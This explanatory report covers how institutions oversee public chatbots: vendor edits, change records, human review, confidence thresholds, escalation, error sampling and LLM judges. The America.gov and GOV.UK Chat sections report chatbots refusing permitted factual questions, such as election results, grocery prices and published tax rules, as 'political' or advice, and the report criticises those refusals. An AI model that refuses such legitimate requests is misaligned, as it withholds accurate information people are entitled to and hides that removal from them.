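A vendor can also change how a chatbot produces its answers. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about their eating. Researchers had designed Tessa around prewritten replies, but Kate Wells reported for NPR that Cass, the company running it, had added a feature that used generative AI. The charity withdrew Tessa at the end of May 2023, after an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that it had advised her to count calories and lose weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity's chief executive,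 Liz Thompson, said Cass had added the feature without the charity's knowledge or approval. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered the change.

Both statements may be true. The charity could have controlled its own staff's edits perfectly and still lost control of the answers, because the vendor had a permission the charity had not thought about. Institutions should list the vendor among those who can change answers. The contract should require the vendor to get written consent before switching on a new way of generating answers, and to give notice early enough for domain staff to test it first.

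### America.gov

People at the top of an institution can also put pressure on its chatbot's answers. President Donald Trump launched America.gov in Washington on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration runs the site and the White House's National Design Studio built it, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and links to official pages, so the agencies that publish those pages supply the facts but don't run the chatbot.

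On the first day, many of those facts contradicted the president. In ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), Associated Press reporters recorded a reply that official sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the result of the 2020 election. Asked about a third term, the chatbot cited the constitutional limit of two. It attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. Trump had just described himself as the first president to refuse his salary, but the chatbot listed three who had done so before him. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that it also rejected Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

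The chatbot's replies began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the reporters asked again about the election, it declined to answer "political questions", and it gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. It soon began refusing questions about economic data too. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to answer a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, but refused the question that afternoon. By the evening, it was answering such questions again.

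At about 9:15 the next morning, Avery Lotz, a reporter at Axios, asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election and got the reply "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won. By the time Lotz published these results that afternoon in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (2026), she was getting answers again.

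Reports also differ on what the chatbot still answered. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says the chatbot refused to discuss election fraud on 30 September but still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. Dale reported a refusal the same day when he asked whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history. Both accounts can be right, because the questions were slightly different and users were getting different replies anyway.

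The White House told reporters that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It did not say whether anyone had changed the settings. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the guardrails.

Some of the coverage claims more than this evidence supports. The headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) states that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the Associated Press report beneath it establishes only that the replies changed. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question may fall so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that chance decides the reply. Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently, and the site can reuse a stored reply for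 up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance might be responsible but thought the guardrails might also be shaping replies to suit the president or his party.

Chance is a better explanation for Wednesday's mixed responses than for Tuesday's refusals. On Tuesday, the chatbot refused several questions within hours of answering them plainly, in some cases during the launch itself. This makes a deliberate change likely, but it does not show who made the change or why. An engineer alarmed by the publicity could have tightened a guardrail without instruction from the White House.

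Limiting the scope of America.gov's language model would have been legitimate. People go to a government service site for passports and benefits, and its operators may reasonably keep a language model away from party politics, where a clumsy sentence could look like official campaigning. But the operators could have published the limit before the launch and directed users to the official page on each excluded subject. They could also have applied it regardless of whose claims an answer contradicted, which anyone could test by asking about an earlier president's impeachment.

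The refusals users received were much harder to defend. The count of electoral votes is a public record and the price of groceries is an official statistic, so "political commentary" describes neither well. The refusal Lotz received listed "official information" among the things the chatbot provides. Nobody announced that accurate answers would disappear, and a user who arrived on Tuesday afternoon could not have known that the chatbot had given an answer that morning. Removing a correct answer can mislead people less than publishing a false one, but the removal is much harder for them to detect.

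If the Bureau of Labor Statistics had been the answer owner for prices, the operators would have had to get its agreement, or at least give it a reason, before withdrawing its figures. Ownership will matter more in 2027, when Stan expects people to apply for and track services such as Medicare and passports through the site. Trump's executive order gave the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect. Those instructions would be a natural place to settle which agency owns which answers.

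A university could face the same problem on a smaller scale. A senior manager, embarrassed by the number of complaints about teaching, might ask the central team to stop the chatbot from explaining how to complain. The resulting refusals would look the same in the logs as refusals of out-of-scope questions.

### A record for each edit

Reporters had to reconstruct the changes to America.gov from screenshots, and Moffatt had to use a screenshot to prove Air Canada's mistake. An institution should be able to explain a change from its own records, and it needs at least six entries to do so.

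| Entry | What the institution can do with it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | Ask the person who decided, even if a vendor's moderator handled the text later | Deputy registrar |
| When it went live | Work out which students saw which version | 3 November 2026, 10:55 |
| Why | Tell a correction from a convenient removal | The reply gave students on six-week courses the full-term deadline |
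| Old text | Restore the answer, or check what a student says she was told | "You can drop a course without penalty until 12 November" |
| Approver | Confirm that a second person who knows the rule agreed | Head of registration |
| Review date | Find the answer again before it goes out of date | 1 February 2027 |

The new text doesn't need its own entry while it is live, because the next edit will save it as the old text. The reason for the edit deserves the most care. Someone else can check a reason that names the fault and the rule, but "Updated for accuracy" would fit almost any edit, including the removal of an accurate answer.

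The record has to cover changes to settings as well as to the wording of answers. If the central team narrows the permitted scope or adds a guardrail, the entry should give the previous setting as the "old text" and list the subjects the chatbot will no longer answer questions about. The institution should also tell users about such a change, because they cannot see the record. Vendors' changes need the same kind of entry. An access log like GOV.UK Chat's is useful supporting evidence, but knowing when someone opened the administration tool does not show what, if anything, they changed.

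Argonne's append-only store is a good model for the record, since an entry is weak evidence if its author can quietly rewrite it. The institution should keep entries longer than it might expect to need them. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, but the tribunal ruled on Moffatt's claim more than a year after he used Air Canada's chatbot.

In an emergency, staff can fill in the approver's entry later. A nurse at a university health centre who finds the chatbot giving a dangerous dose should be able to have the answer taken down that night. Her entry would show the approver as "outstanding" until a colleague with the right knowledge confirmed the removal or restored the answer.

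## Choosing when a person checks an answer

Institutions have four main ways to balance safety and speed when checking a chatbot's answers. A nurse can review every health answer before release, which would keep students from reading a wrong dose but would also make those asking about clinic hours wait. She can instead review answers after release, but if she takes down a dangerous one at night, she may be too late for the students who have already read it. The chatbot can also escalate only uncertain or sensitive questions, or the institution can leave the check to users, giving them links to the sources and a warning that the answer may be wrong.

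### Caddy, whose answers a supervisor approves

Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on problems such as debt and benefits. Trainee advisers would message a supervisor about cases that were too hard for them, but as demand grew the supervisors could not keep up. The branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built Caddy, an assistant that drafts replies to these messages. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it works. The adviser types a question about a client's problem into the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts a reply with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections in a text box and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves the reply, the adviser receives it with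 the supervisor's additions and explains it to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

*Caddy*, by the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), summarises the official evaluation of the tool, which i.AI helped develop for wider use. In a randomised controlled trial, 80% of the drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision. Drafting, checking and returning a reply took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, the results came from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and the advisers themselves reported whether they could resolve the problem. Neither the confidence figure nor the resolution figure measures accuracy, because an adviser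 may feel just as confident in a wrong answer that a supervisor has approved.

i.AI's summary does not include the size of the control group or how i.AI chose its members. The choice can affect the result. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the team describes people in control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test, which makes the groups more alike and hides some of the tool's effect. It suggests randomising whole teams instead of individuals, or giving everyone the tool at staggered dates. It doesn't link the borrowed laptops to the Caddy trial in particular.

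Accounts of the time saved also differ. Stanford Justice Innovation reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four and calls this a 50% drop, although it is 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a copy of a Sky News report, says the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. These could both be right, since one describes replies to advisers and the other describes phone calls. Advisers probably got their replies in about half the time, but none of these figures measures how many minutes a day each supervisor spent checking.

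The 80% figure is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as the share that were correct. As an invented example, suppose that 250 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and the supervisors rejected 200 of those and no others. They would have approved 80% of the drafts, as in the trial, and 50 wrong answers would have gone to advisers. To find out how many approved replies were correct, somebody other than the supervisor would have to grade a sample of them.

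Stanford Justice Innovation explains some of the unsatisfactory drafts. Caddy's two sources did not always cover specialised welfare and debt cases, and Caddy handled vague questions poorly. The developers therefore considered adding sources and planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. Both changes would reduce the number of bad drafts, which supervisors could not do by checking more carefully.

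Caddy had an advantage over most public chatbots because supervisors were already answering these questions. Reading a draft could replace writing a reply, and the client already had a person to talk to while waiting. The time saved depends on the question. The digital agency dxw worked on a similar tool for staff at England's Department for Education. Its *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) warns that such tools save no time on simple questions that staff can answer from memory, and that staff must be able to recognise a wrong answer. Review before release therefore works best for questions that take a while to research but whose answers the checker knows enough to judge.

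Even so, some advisers found the wait for a supervisor frustrating and wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice had to defend the supervisor's role when he presented Caddy to Scottish charities. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), he calls the role a crucial safeguard where accuracy matters most, but he plans to automate responses that prove consistently correct. He adds that immigration advisers in Britain legally need accreditation, and that Caddy can operate under those rules because an accredited supervisor validates whatever it drafts.

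By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy, and i.AI described it in *Building better frontline services* as sending responses for human checks "when needed". Supervisors originally had to review every response, so the new wording suggests that Citizens Advice has moved towards checking selected answers, though i.AI does not explain who selects them. i.AI also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which is not comparable with the 80% of drafts that supervisors passed.

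### How many wrong answers get past the check

An institution can estimate what a check achieves with a short formula:

wrong answers reaching users = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* is the share of answers that a person checks before release, and *d* is the share of errors that the person catches when checking. All the figures used with this formula are illustrative. If there are 2,000 questions and 10% of the answers are wrong, there are 200 wrong answers. If staff check everything and catch 60% of the errors, they stop 120, and 80 still get through. If they have time to check only half the answers, 140 get through.

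The institution can cut the 80 uncaught errors to 40 by raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, or by halving the error rate to 5%. Halving the error rate is usually better if it only requires correcting a few pages, because the corrections protect every later user without further checking. Training checkers or giving them more time is more useful when the errors have many unrelated causes.

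The logs should show *N* and *c*. Domain staff can estimate *e* by grading a sample of answers, and the central team can estimate *d* by planting known errors among the drafts. Without that test, a manager may assume that *d* is close to 1, and the formula will then show almost no wrong answers reaching users, however poor the checking is.

### Confidence thresholds

An institution that can't check every answer needs a way to choose which ones a person sees. Many products use a confidence score, a number the software gives a possible answer. The University of California, Santa Barbara, began with chatbots in five departments in 2022 and had 19 about two and a half years later, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI-Powered Student Support Chatbots Across Campus* (2025). Its chatbots give an ordinary answer only when the score is above 85%. Otherwise, each department can choose whether the chatbot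 gives a "low confidence response", which links to pages that might help, or passes the question to staff.

Student Health switched off low-confidence responses, so questions that would have received one go to staff instead, through a form that lets someone follow up. This is sensible for a health service because a worried student could easily treat a loosely related page as medical advice. However, the student may have to wait, since 30% of conversations across the university took place outside business hours. An orientation office might reasonably prefer to keep offering low-confidence links, since a student who follows a poor link about campus tours loses only a few minutes.

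It is tempting to read the 85% cut-off as a promise that no more than 15 in 100 of the answers users see are wrong. That would follow only if the score were calibrated, meaning that among answers with a score of *s*, the share that are right is also *s*:

P(right | score = *s*) = *s*.

ZenML's account, which summarises a webinar hosted by the chatbot's supplier and the consortium Internet2, contains no data on how often answers above the cut-off were right. The supplier's figure of about 98% accuracy refers to how well the software understands different phrasings of a question. A chatbot that understands a question can still answer it wrongly if it uses an out-of-date page.

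Whether a score tracks correctness depends on what the software measures. If the score reflects how closely a passage matches the question, an outdated refund page will score as high as the current one. If it reflects the probability the language model assigned to its own words, a common misconception may score higher than an unusual local rule.

An institution can test the score on its own answers. Suppose answer owners grade 200 past answers that scored between 85% and 90%, and find that 140 are right. In that band, the chance of a right answer is about 70%. They should repeat the test after any change of model, and for each major subject, because good results on library questions can hide poor ones on visas.

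A badly calibrated score can still be useful if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The formula above assumes that checked answers are wrong as often as the rest. If staff concentrate on low-scoring answers, and a share *e*ₗ of those are wrong, the number of wrong answers reaching users becomes

*N* × (*e* − *c* × *e*ₗ × *d*).

In the earlier example of 2,000 questions, if staff can check 400 and catch 60% of the errors they see, choosing the 400 at random lets 176 wrong answers reach users. If they instead check the 400 with the lowest scores, and a quarter of those answers are wrong, 140 wrong answers reach users. Using the scores spares 36 people a wrong answer with no extra checking, but staff also handle 300 questions that the chatbot would have answered correctly. Raising the cut-off would catch more errors but add to that unnecessary work, and it would still miss wrong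 answers that score 99%.

### Questions for a person, whatever the score

Some questions should go to a person even when the chatbot could answer them correctly. A student who asks "How do I withdraw from everything?" may get accurate instructions for the form when she needs someone to ask whether she is all right. The University of Notre Dame gives its departments a list of nine situations in which a chatbot should send the user elsewhere. The questions and destinations below are invented.

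| Situation | A student's message | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has no confident answer | "Does my summer certificate count towards the scholarship?" | The answer owner for scholarships |
| The question is out of scope | "Is my landlord allowed to keep my deposit?" | A legal advice service |
| The question concerns the person's own records | "Have you received my transcript?" | Admissions |
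| The person wants an exception or a decision | "My father died. Can I still drop the course?" | The registrar |
| The person raises a wellbeing or mental health concern | "I can't cope with this term" | The counselling service, with a crisis line at night |
| There is a safety emergency | "There's smoke in our corridor" | The emergency number, on screen immediately |
| The person reports harassment or discrimination | "My supervisor keeps messaging me late at night" | The office that investigates such reports |
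| The person asks for a human | "Can I talk to someone?" | Live chat, or a telephone number with its hours |
| The person complains about the chatbot | "You told me the wrong date" | The central team and the answer owner |

A confidence score helps only with the top row. For the other rows, the software has to recognise the type of message. At Santa Barbara, it alerts staff immediately when it detects threatening words or other signs of concern, and the university can adjust its sensitivity. But the departments found that "counselor" could mean an academic adviser or a psychologist, so each now has to write a reply that defines the term for its own users. Without that reply, a distressed student who asked for a counselor might be given an appointment with an academic adviser.

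Notre Dame tells departments to confirm with the receiving office before launch that it will accept questions the chatbot passes on, adding that "a form nobody monitors is not an escalation path." A form that someone reads the next morning is good enough for a scholarship question, but someone reporting smoke in a corridor needs a number to call. The university also requires a way to get information without the chatbot, which can break down or stop when it reaches its spending limit.

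When a chatbot passes a question to staff, the log should record why. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and AI systems do together. It requires that a deliberate decision not to answer be distinguishable from low confidence, silence, a timeout or a failure. Fifty visa questions might reach staff in a week because the rules send them there, which means the system is working as intended, or because the search keeps failing, in which case someone should look at the visa pages.

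### Keeping the reply for the next person

Escalation wastes staff time when they have to answer the same question repeatedly. Shahid and colleagues give the example of an imagined organisation of 500 people whose chatbot answers about 70% of staff questions adequately. An employee asks whether parental leave is the same for adoption, which the policy document does not make clear. The chatbot passes the question to the human resources (HR) department, where someone replies by email. Three weeks later another employee asks the same question, and the chatbot still cannot answer it.

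Under CHAP, the chatbot would send HR a short question with three replies to choose from: yes, no, or decide case by case. If nobody responds by the deadline, the reply defaults to "case by case". In the example, someone in HR taps "yes" within thirty seconds. The software stores the reply in the knowledge base under the relevant section of the leave policy, and the chatbot can use it the next time an employee asks.

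In the example, the software sensibly stores a reply only if a person has given one, so the default protects the waiting employee without becoming policy. But thirty seconds is very little time to make a rule for 500 people. The person in HR may have been thinking of one employee's circumstances, but the stored reply will also go to people who are fostering a child they hope to adopt. Any member of the HR team can settle the question, and the stored entry has no second approver or review date. An institution using this method should add both, and HR should correct the policy document, because some employees will read it instead of asking the chatbot.

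Some replies should not be stored. If the registrar lets a bereaved student drop a course after the deadline, that decision applies only to that student, and the chatbot must not present it to others as the rule. Staff could mark each reply as "general rule" or "this case only" when they send it, with "this case only" as the default.

CHAP is a draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, and the parental leave case is an illustration, not a test. Others are working towards the same goal. Citizens Advice planned a bank of vetted Caddy answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and thought it might eventually support a chatbot for clients with basic legal questions. Santa Barbara's supplier was testing software that finds low-confidence answers, researches better ones and presents them to staff for approval. In both cases a person checks an answer once and many people receive it, so careful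 checking becomes more practical, but a wrong answer approved by mistake can mislead all of them.

### Checking after users have read the answer

Review after release lets the chatbot answer at any hour and lets staff check answers when they have time. In the formula, *c* is zero, so all 200 wrong answers reach users in the first month. Review reduces errors later. If staff find that one outdated page caused 50 of those answers and correct it, a similar month will produce 150 wrong answers. Staff can find such problems by checking a well-chosen sample of conversations.

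Reading whole conversations can also reveal faults that no one would notice by approving drafts one at a time. At Santa Barbara, a chatbot gave incorrect information about one department because it drew on another department's website. An approver who only rewrote the draft would have left the error on that page.

A delay in checking matters most when users act on an answer quickly and cannot undo it. A wrong library closing time does little harm, but a student who drops a course on bad advice may lose her visa before anyone reads the log. Monthly review is too slow for subjects like this. The institution needs to check the answer before release, use a fixed answer that staff have already approved, or send the question to a person.

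### The user as the checker

In DSIT's record of GOV.UK Chat, the only human review is the user's own check of the linked pages. New users see a notice that the tool uses AI and may occasionally be wrong, and each answer comes with a reminder to check it.

Users can check an answer against the linked page at any hour, and this takes almost no staff time. The user also knows things about her own situation that she may not have typed. Suppose, using invented rules, that a student asks how many hours she may work and the chatbot replies "20 a week". If the linked page says "20 a week in term time", she will see at a glance that the answer left out a condition, and she knows she is asking about the summer. But if her type of visa has a different limit on a page that the search never found, the link will seem to confirm the wrong answer. She asked because she did not know the rule, so she is unlikely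 to notice that a page is missing.

Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether they can spot errors. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users in the Government Digital Service's first public experiment found the responses useful, although the answers fell short of the accuracy that GOV.UK demands and a few contained invented information. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, while 73% of users found the chatbot useful. The surveys covered different people, so the comparison is rough, but perceived usefulness seems to have changed much less than accuracy.

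If the 90% score means that about one answer in ten has something wrong with it, users still have many mistakes to catch and may not realise it. In its press release on the chatbot's arrival in the GOV.UK app, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promises "clear, reliable answers instantly" and contrasts this with searching through 80,000 web pages. Users who believe the promise have little reason to open the links, and reading every linked page would take up much of the time the chatbot saved.

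A link to the source can reduce the number of users who act on a wrong answer, but not the number who receive one. If a user finds a mistake, other users may still get the same wrong answer unless she reports it and someone corrects the source. The link may not protect the institution legally either. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even though the answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

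Links and a warning are therefore enough only where users can easily confirm the answer and a mistake does little harm, as with library opening hours. For a refund deadline, a university could have the chatbot immediately give a fixed answer that the student accounts office approves each term. For visas, the chatbot could explain the general rules, and the visa office could read those answers the next morning. Any question about what a particular student may do would go straight to an adviser.

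## Finding wrong answers among thousands of conversations

A visa office can read all of a day's visa answers if there are only thirty, but nobody can read everything a busy chatbot writes. GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch on 14 May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Staff have to choose which answers to read, and how they choose determines which errors they find.

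### Ratings and complaints

The easiest evidence to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating from users. Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026), in *chATLAS*, describe a rating button on an assistant for physicists who work on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The software stores each rating with the conversation, so anyone investigating a thumbs-down can see the question and the answer, without which the rating would be almost useless.

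Few users give feedback. GOV.UK Chat's web pilot had 10,136 users, and the Government Digital Service analysed 576 survey responses. According to the consumer organisation Which?, app users have to open a three-dot menu to find the feedback option.

A more serious problem is that users can report only the errors they notice. In research that the Government Digital Service described in 2024, some users thought GOV.UK Chat could not be wrong because its information came from GOV.UK. Some were confident they would spot any inaccuracy, and others believed they would get a wrong answer only if they asked the question badly, so they would probably blame themselves and report nothing. After the team rewrote the opening messages, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, but users can know this and still be unable to identify the wrong answers.

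Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, users notice a fifth of the errors, and one in ten of those who notice clicks thumbs-down. The institution then gets two thumbs-down for wrong answers. It may get more from students who were correctly told that they had missed a deadline. Ratings help staff find broken links, irrelevant replies and irritating refusals, which users can judge for themselves, but they rarely help them find a wrong date in a confident answer.

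Complaints are more informative because the person complaining has usually learned the right answer, as Jake Moffatt had when he wrote to Air Canada. Staff who receive such a complaint should search the logs for other people who got the same wrong answer.

But complaints come after the harm is done, and some errors almost never lead to one. A student wrongly told that she qualifies for a bursary will find out when the university turns her down, but one wrongly told that she doesn't qualify won't apply, and may never learn that she could have had the money.

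### Unanswered questions and support tickets

Staff can use the log of unanswered questions to find gaps in the knowledge base and cases where the chatbot refuses too readily. During the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service noticed that the chatbot could not confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, so it had the chatbot ask for clarification.

Some refusals are correct, and someone who knows the guidance has to judge which. Ruby Flanagan, a writer at Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It refused three times, and refused again when she asked how to reduce the estate's value for inheritance tax purposes. GOV.UK Chat is not supposed to give advice, but a reviewer should decide whether it could have explained the published rules instead.

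This log of unanswered questions doesn't include the wrong answers the chatbot gave. A team that works only from the log may create new errors, because each time it fills a gap, the chatbot answers a question it used to refuse, and that answer could be wrong.

Emails and calls to the department can reveal errors that nobody has recognised as the chatbot's. Suppose the student accounts office usually gets ten emails a week about refund deadlines, then gets forty. The senders may just be confused, and few will mention where they read the date, so staff need to ask. Emails and calls miss everyone who acted on an answer without contacting the office. A fall in their number is also ambiguous, because people are as unlikely to call after a convincing wrong answer as after a right one.

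### Random samples

All of this evidence appears only when something has visibly gone wrong. An institution can estimate its chatbot's error rate by having software pick a random sample of answers and someone who knows the subject check each one, whether or not the user was happy with it.

Suppose an expert checks 100 answers and finds 10 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but another 100 answers would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this uncertainty, gives the range of error rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample:

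(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of checked answers that were wrong, *n* is the number checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 errors in 100, the interval for the chatbot's overall error rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If next month's sample contains six errors, the manager can't yet say that the chatbot has improved.

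Even if staff find no errors in a sample of 100 answers, the true error rate could still be about 3%. For an error rate of *e*, the chance of drawing 100 correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *e* is 3%.

Small samples also miss rare faults. If one outdated page spoils 1 answer in 200, a sample of 100 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of including at least one spoiled answer. Staff would have to check about 600 answers to raise that chance to 95%.

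| Answers checked | Likely error rate if 10% of the sample is wrong | Highest likely error rate if none is wrong | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 answer in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 13.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.0% | 39% |
| 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0.6% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0.3% | 99% |

These calculations assume that the software picks each answer independently. Several answers from one conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. The calculations also assume that the experts catch every error. If they overlook a fifth of the errors, the answers they checked probably contained 12 or 13 rather than the 10 they found, and checking more answers in the same way won't correct the undercount.

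A sample large enough for the whole institution may be far too small for any one department. If a university has 20 departments that each receive an equal share of the questions, a sample of 100 contains about five answers for each. Even if all five are right, the department's error rate could still be as high as 45%. Real shares are uneven, so small offices have even fewer answers in the sample. If visas account for 2% of questions, a sample of 100 will contain two visa answers on average, and 13% of the time it will contain none. The head of the visa office therefore learns almost nothing about the visa answers from a report that the chatbot is 90% accurate overall.

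### Samples weighted towards high-stakes subjects

The remedy is to sample more heavily where an error would do the most harm. Suppose a tenth of a university's chatbot answers concern visas, fees or financial aid. Staff check 100 of these and 100 of the rest, and find 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The error rate for answers about visas, fees and financial aid is then probably between 13% and 29%, which is a precise enough estimate to act on.

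They must not simply add the two groups together. That would give 25 errors in 200, or 12.5%, but high-stakes answers make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each group by its real share gives an overall error rate of

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

This method depends on sorting the questions correctly. "Can I drop chemistry?" looks like a question about courses, but if a student's visa requires full-time study, the answer could also affect her right to stay in the country. Staff should therefore still draw some of the sample at random from all conversations, so that they sometimes read answers on subjects they had assumed were harmless.

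A small department can also combine several months of answers to get a usable number, but the total is meaningful only if the department's pages and the chatbot's model and settings have hardly changed in that time.

### Scoring by another model

Software can score every answer. Usually, a second language model, called the judge, scores the chatbot's answer using the question and a reference answer. Egan and colleagues use their judge only to assess whether the answer is correct. The Government Digital Service uses finer measures, including factual precision and factual recall. Precision is normally the share of an answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the answer includes. If the rule is "20 hours a week in term time", the answer "20 hours a week" has high precision but low recall because it omits the restriction to term time.

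Reference answers exist only for prepared test questions. When a student asks something new, the judge may have only the passages the search found to compare the answer with, and it will then approve an outdated answer that accurately copies last year's fee page. Prepared questions can also be easier than real ones. In the CERN tests, a model wrote many of the questions from the documents, and Egan and colleagues caution that such questions do not fully reproduce the ambiguity of what users ask. They add that the judge's limitations also affect the scores. If the judge misunderstands a rule in the same way as the chatbot, it will probably pass the wrong answer.

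A judge that makes mistakes can still save experts a lot of reading. Suppose 500 of 5,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It flags 575 answers, 350 of them wrong, so an expert who reads them finds errors about six times as often as in a random sample. The other 150 errors are among the 4,425 answers the judge passed.

The central team should measure how often the judge is right by running it on answers that experts have already scored. It should repeat this test whenever it changes the judge, and staff should keep sampling the answers that the judge passes. GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring similarly uses software to flag possible problems for people to review.

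### How the Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat

The testing of GOV.UK Chat is the fullest public example of these methods. Subject experts at HMRC, the British tax authority, scored the accuracy of its answers, and the developers compared answers with examples written by content designers, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The developers also used automated tests to check the effect of each change to the system.

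They then ran two public pilots. In the web pilot, which began on business pages, users asked 23,838 questions, and the team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand. In the app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. The 90% covers all topics, so part of the rise may come from a different mix of questions.

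Assessors rated an answer "accurate" only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers that failed answered part of the question correctly, so it would be unfair to say that GOV.UK Chat invents one answer in ten.

The accuracy figure leaves out questions that got no answer. If both percentages apply to the same set of questions, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

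With more than a thousand answers, chance alone would move a figure of 90% by only about two percentage points. A greater weakness is that the published results do not break down accuracy by subject or by the seriousness of the error. Suppose a fifth of questions are about tax. A chatbot that answers 70% of those accurately and 95% of all others averages 90%, the same as one that is 90% accurate on every subject, but the second would be much better for someone with a tax question.

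The average also counts a missing detail and a ruinous mistake as one inaccurate answer each. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) makes this criticism and cites concerns that *The Times* reported from testing of the chatbot. In one exchange, GOV.UK Chat was asked how a £1,000 rise would affect tax-free childcare for a parent with an income of £99,000. It reportedly answered that the parent would still qualify because the scheme had no income cap that mattered at that level. But parents lose the entitlement when their expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000, so a slightly larger rise could be expensive.

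The Government Digital Service has published little about accuracy since the launch. In May it reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gave no new figure. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, describes changes to the screens and further research but gives no accuracy results.

LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, ran its own small set of tax questions and reported accuracy below 90% in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Both results may be right, since tax could be harder than the average subject. LITRG chose its questions instead of drawing them at random from the logs, so its tests show that serious errors occur but not how often. The Government Digital Service could resolve the difference by publishing the chatbot's accuracy on each subject, with the number of answers checked.

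### Writing a scoring guide

An error rate means little unless the people scoring the answers agree on what counts as wrong. A scoring guide defines this in advance. Its most useful part is a set of real answers that show the threshold for each label, and the independent tests of GOV.UK Chat include good examples.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Everything is true and no condition that could change the outcome is missing | Asked by someone with £5,000 of bank interest about tax returns, the chatbot gave the £10,000 threshold and said other factors could matter |
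| Incomplete | Everything is true, but the user needs more | The chatbot told a landlord about the £1,000 tax-free allowance but not that claiming it rules out deducting actual expenses |
| Misleading | A user who acts on the main message could go wrong | The chatbot told someone with a £33,000 pension that they need not repay a winter fuel payment, though the test is total income |
| Wrong | The main message is false | The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax |

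The guide also needs a label for refusals and a rule for deciding when the chatbot should have answered. Severity should be a separate mark, based on what a user would lose by following the answer and whether she could undo the damage. The mistake about capital gains tax could cost someone thousands of pounds, while an equally false answer about a library's closing time would lead only to a wasted trip.

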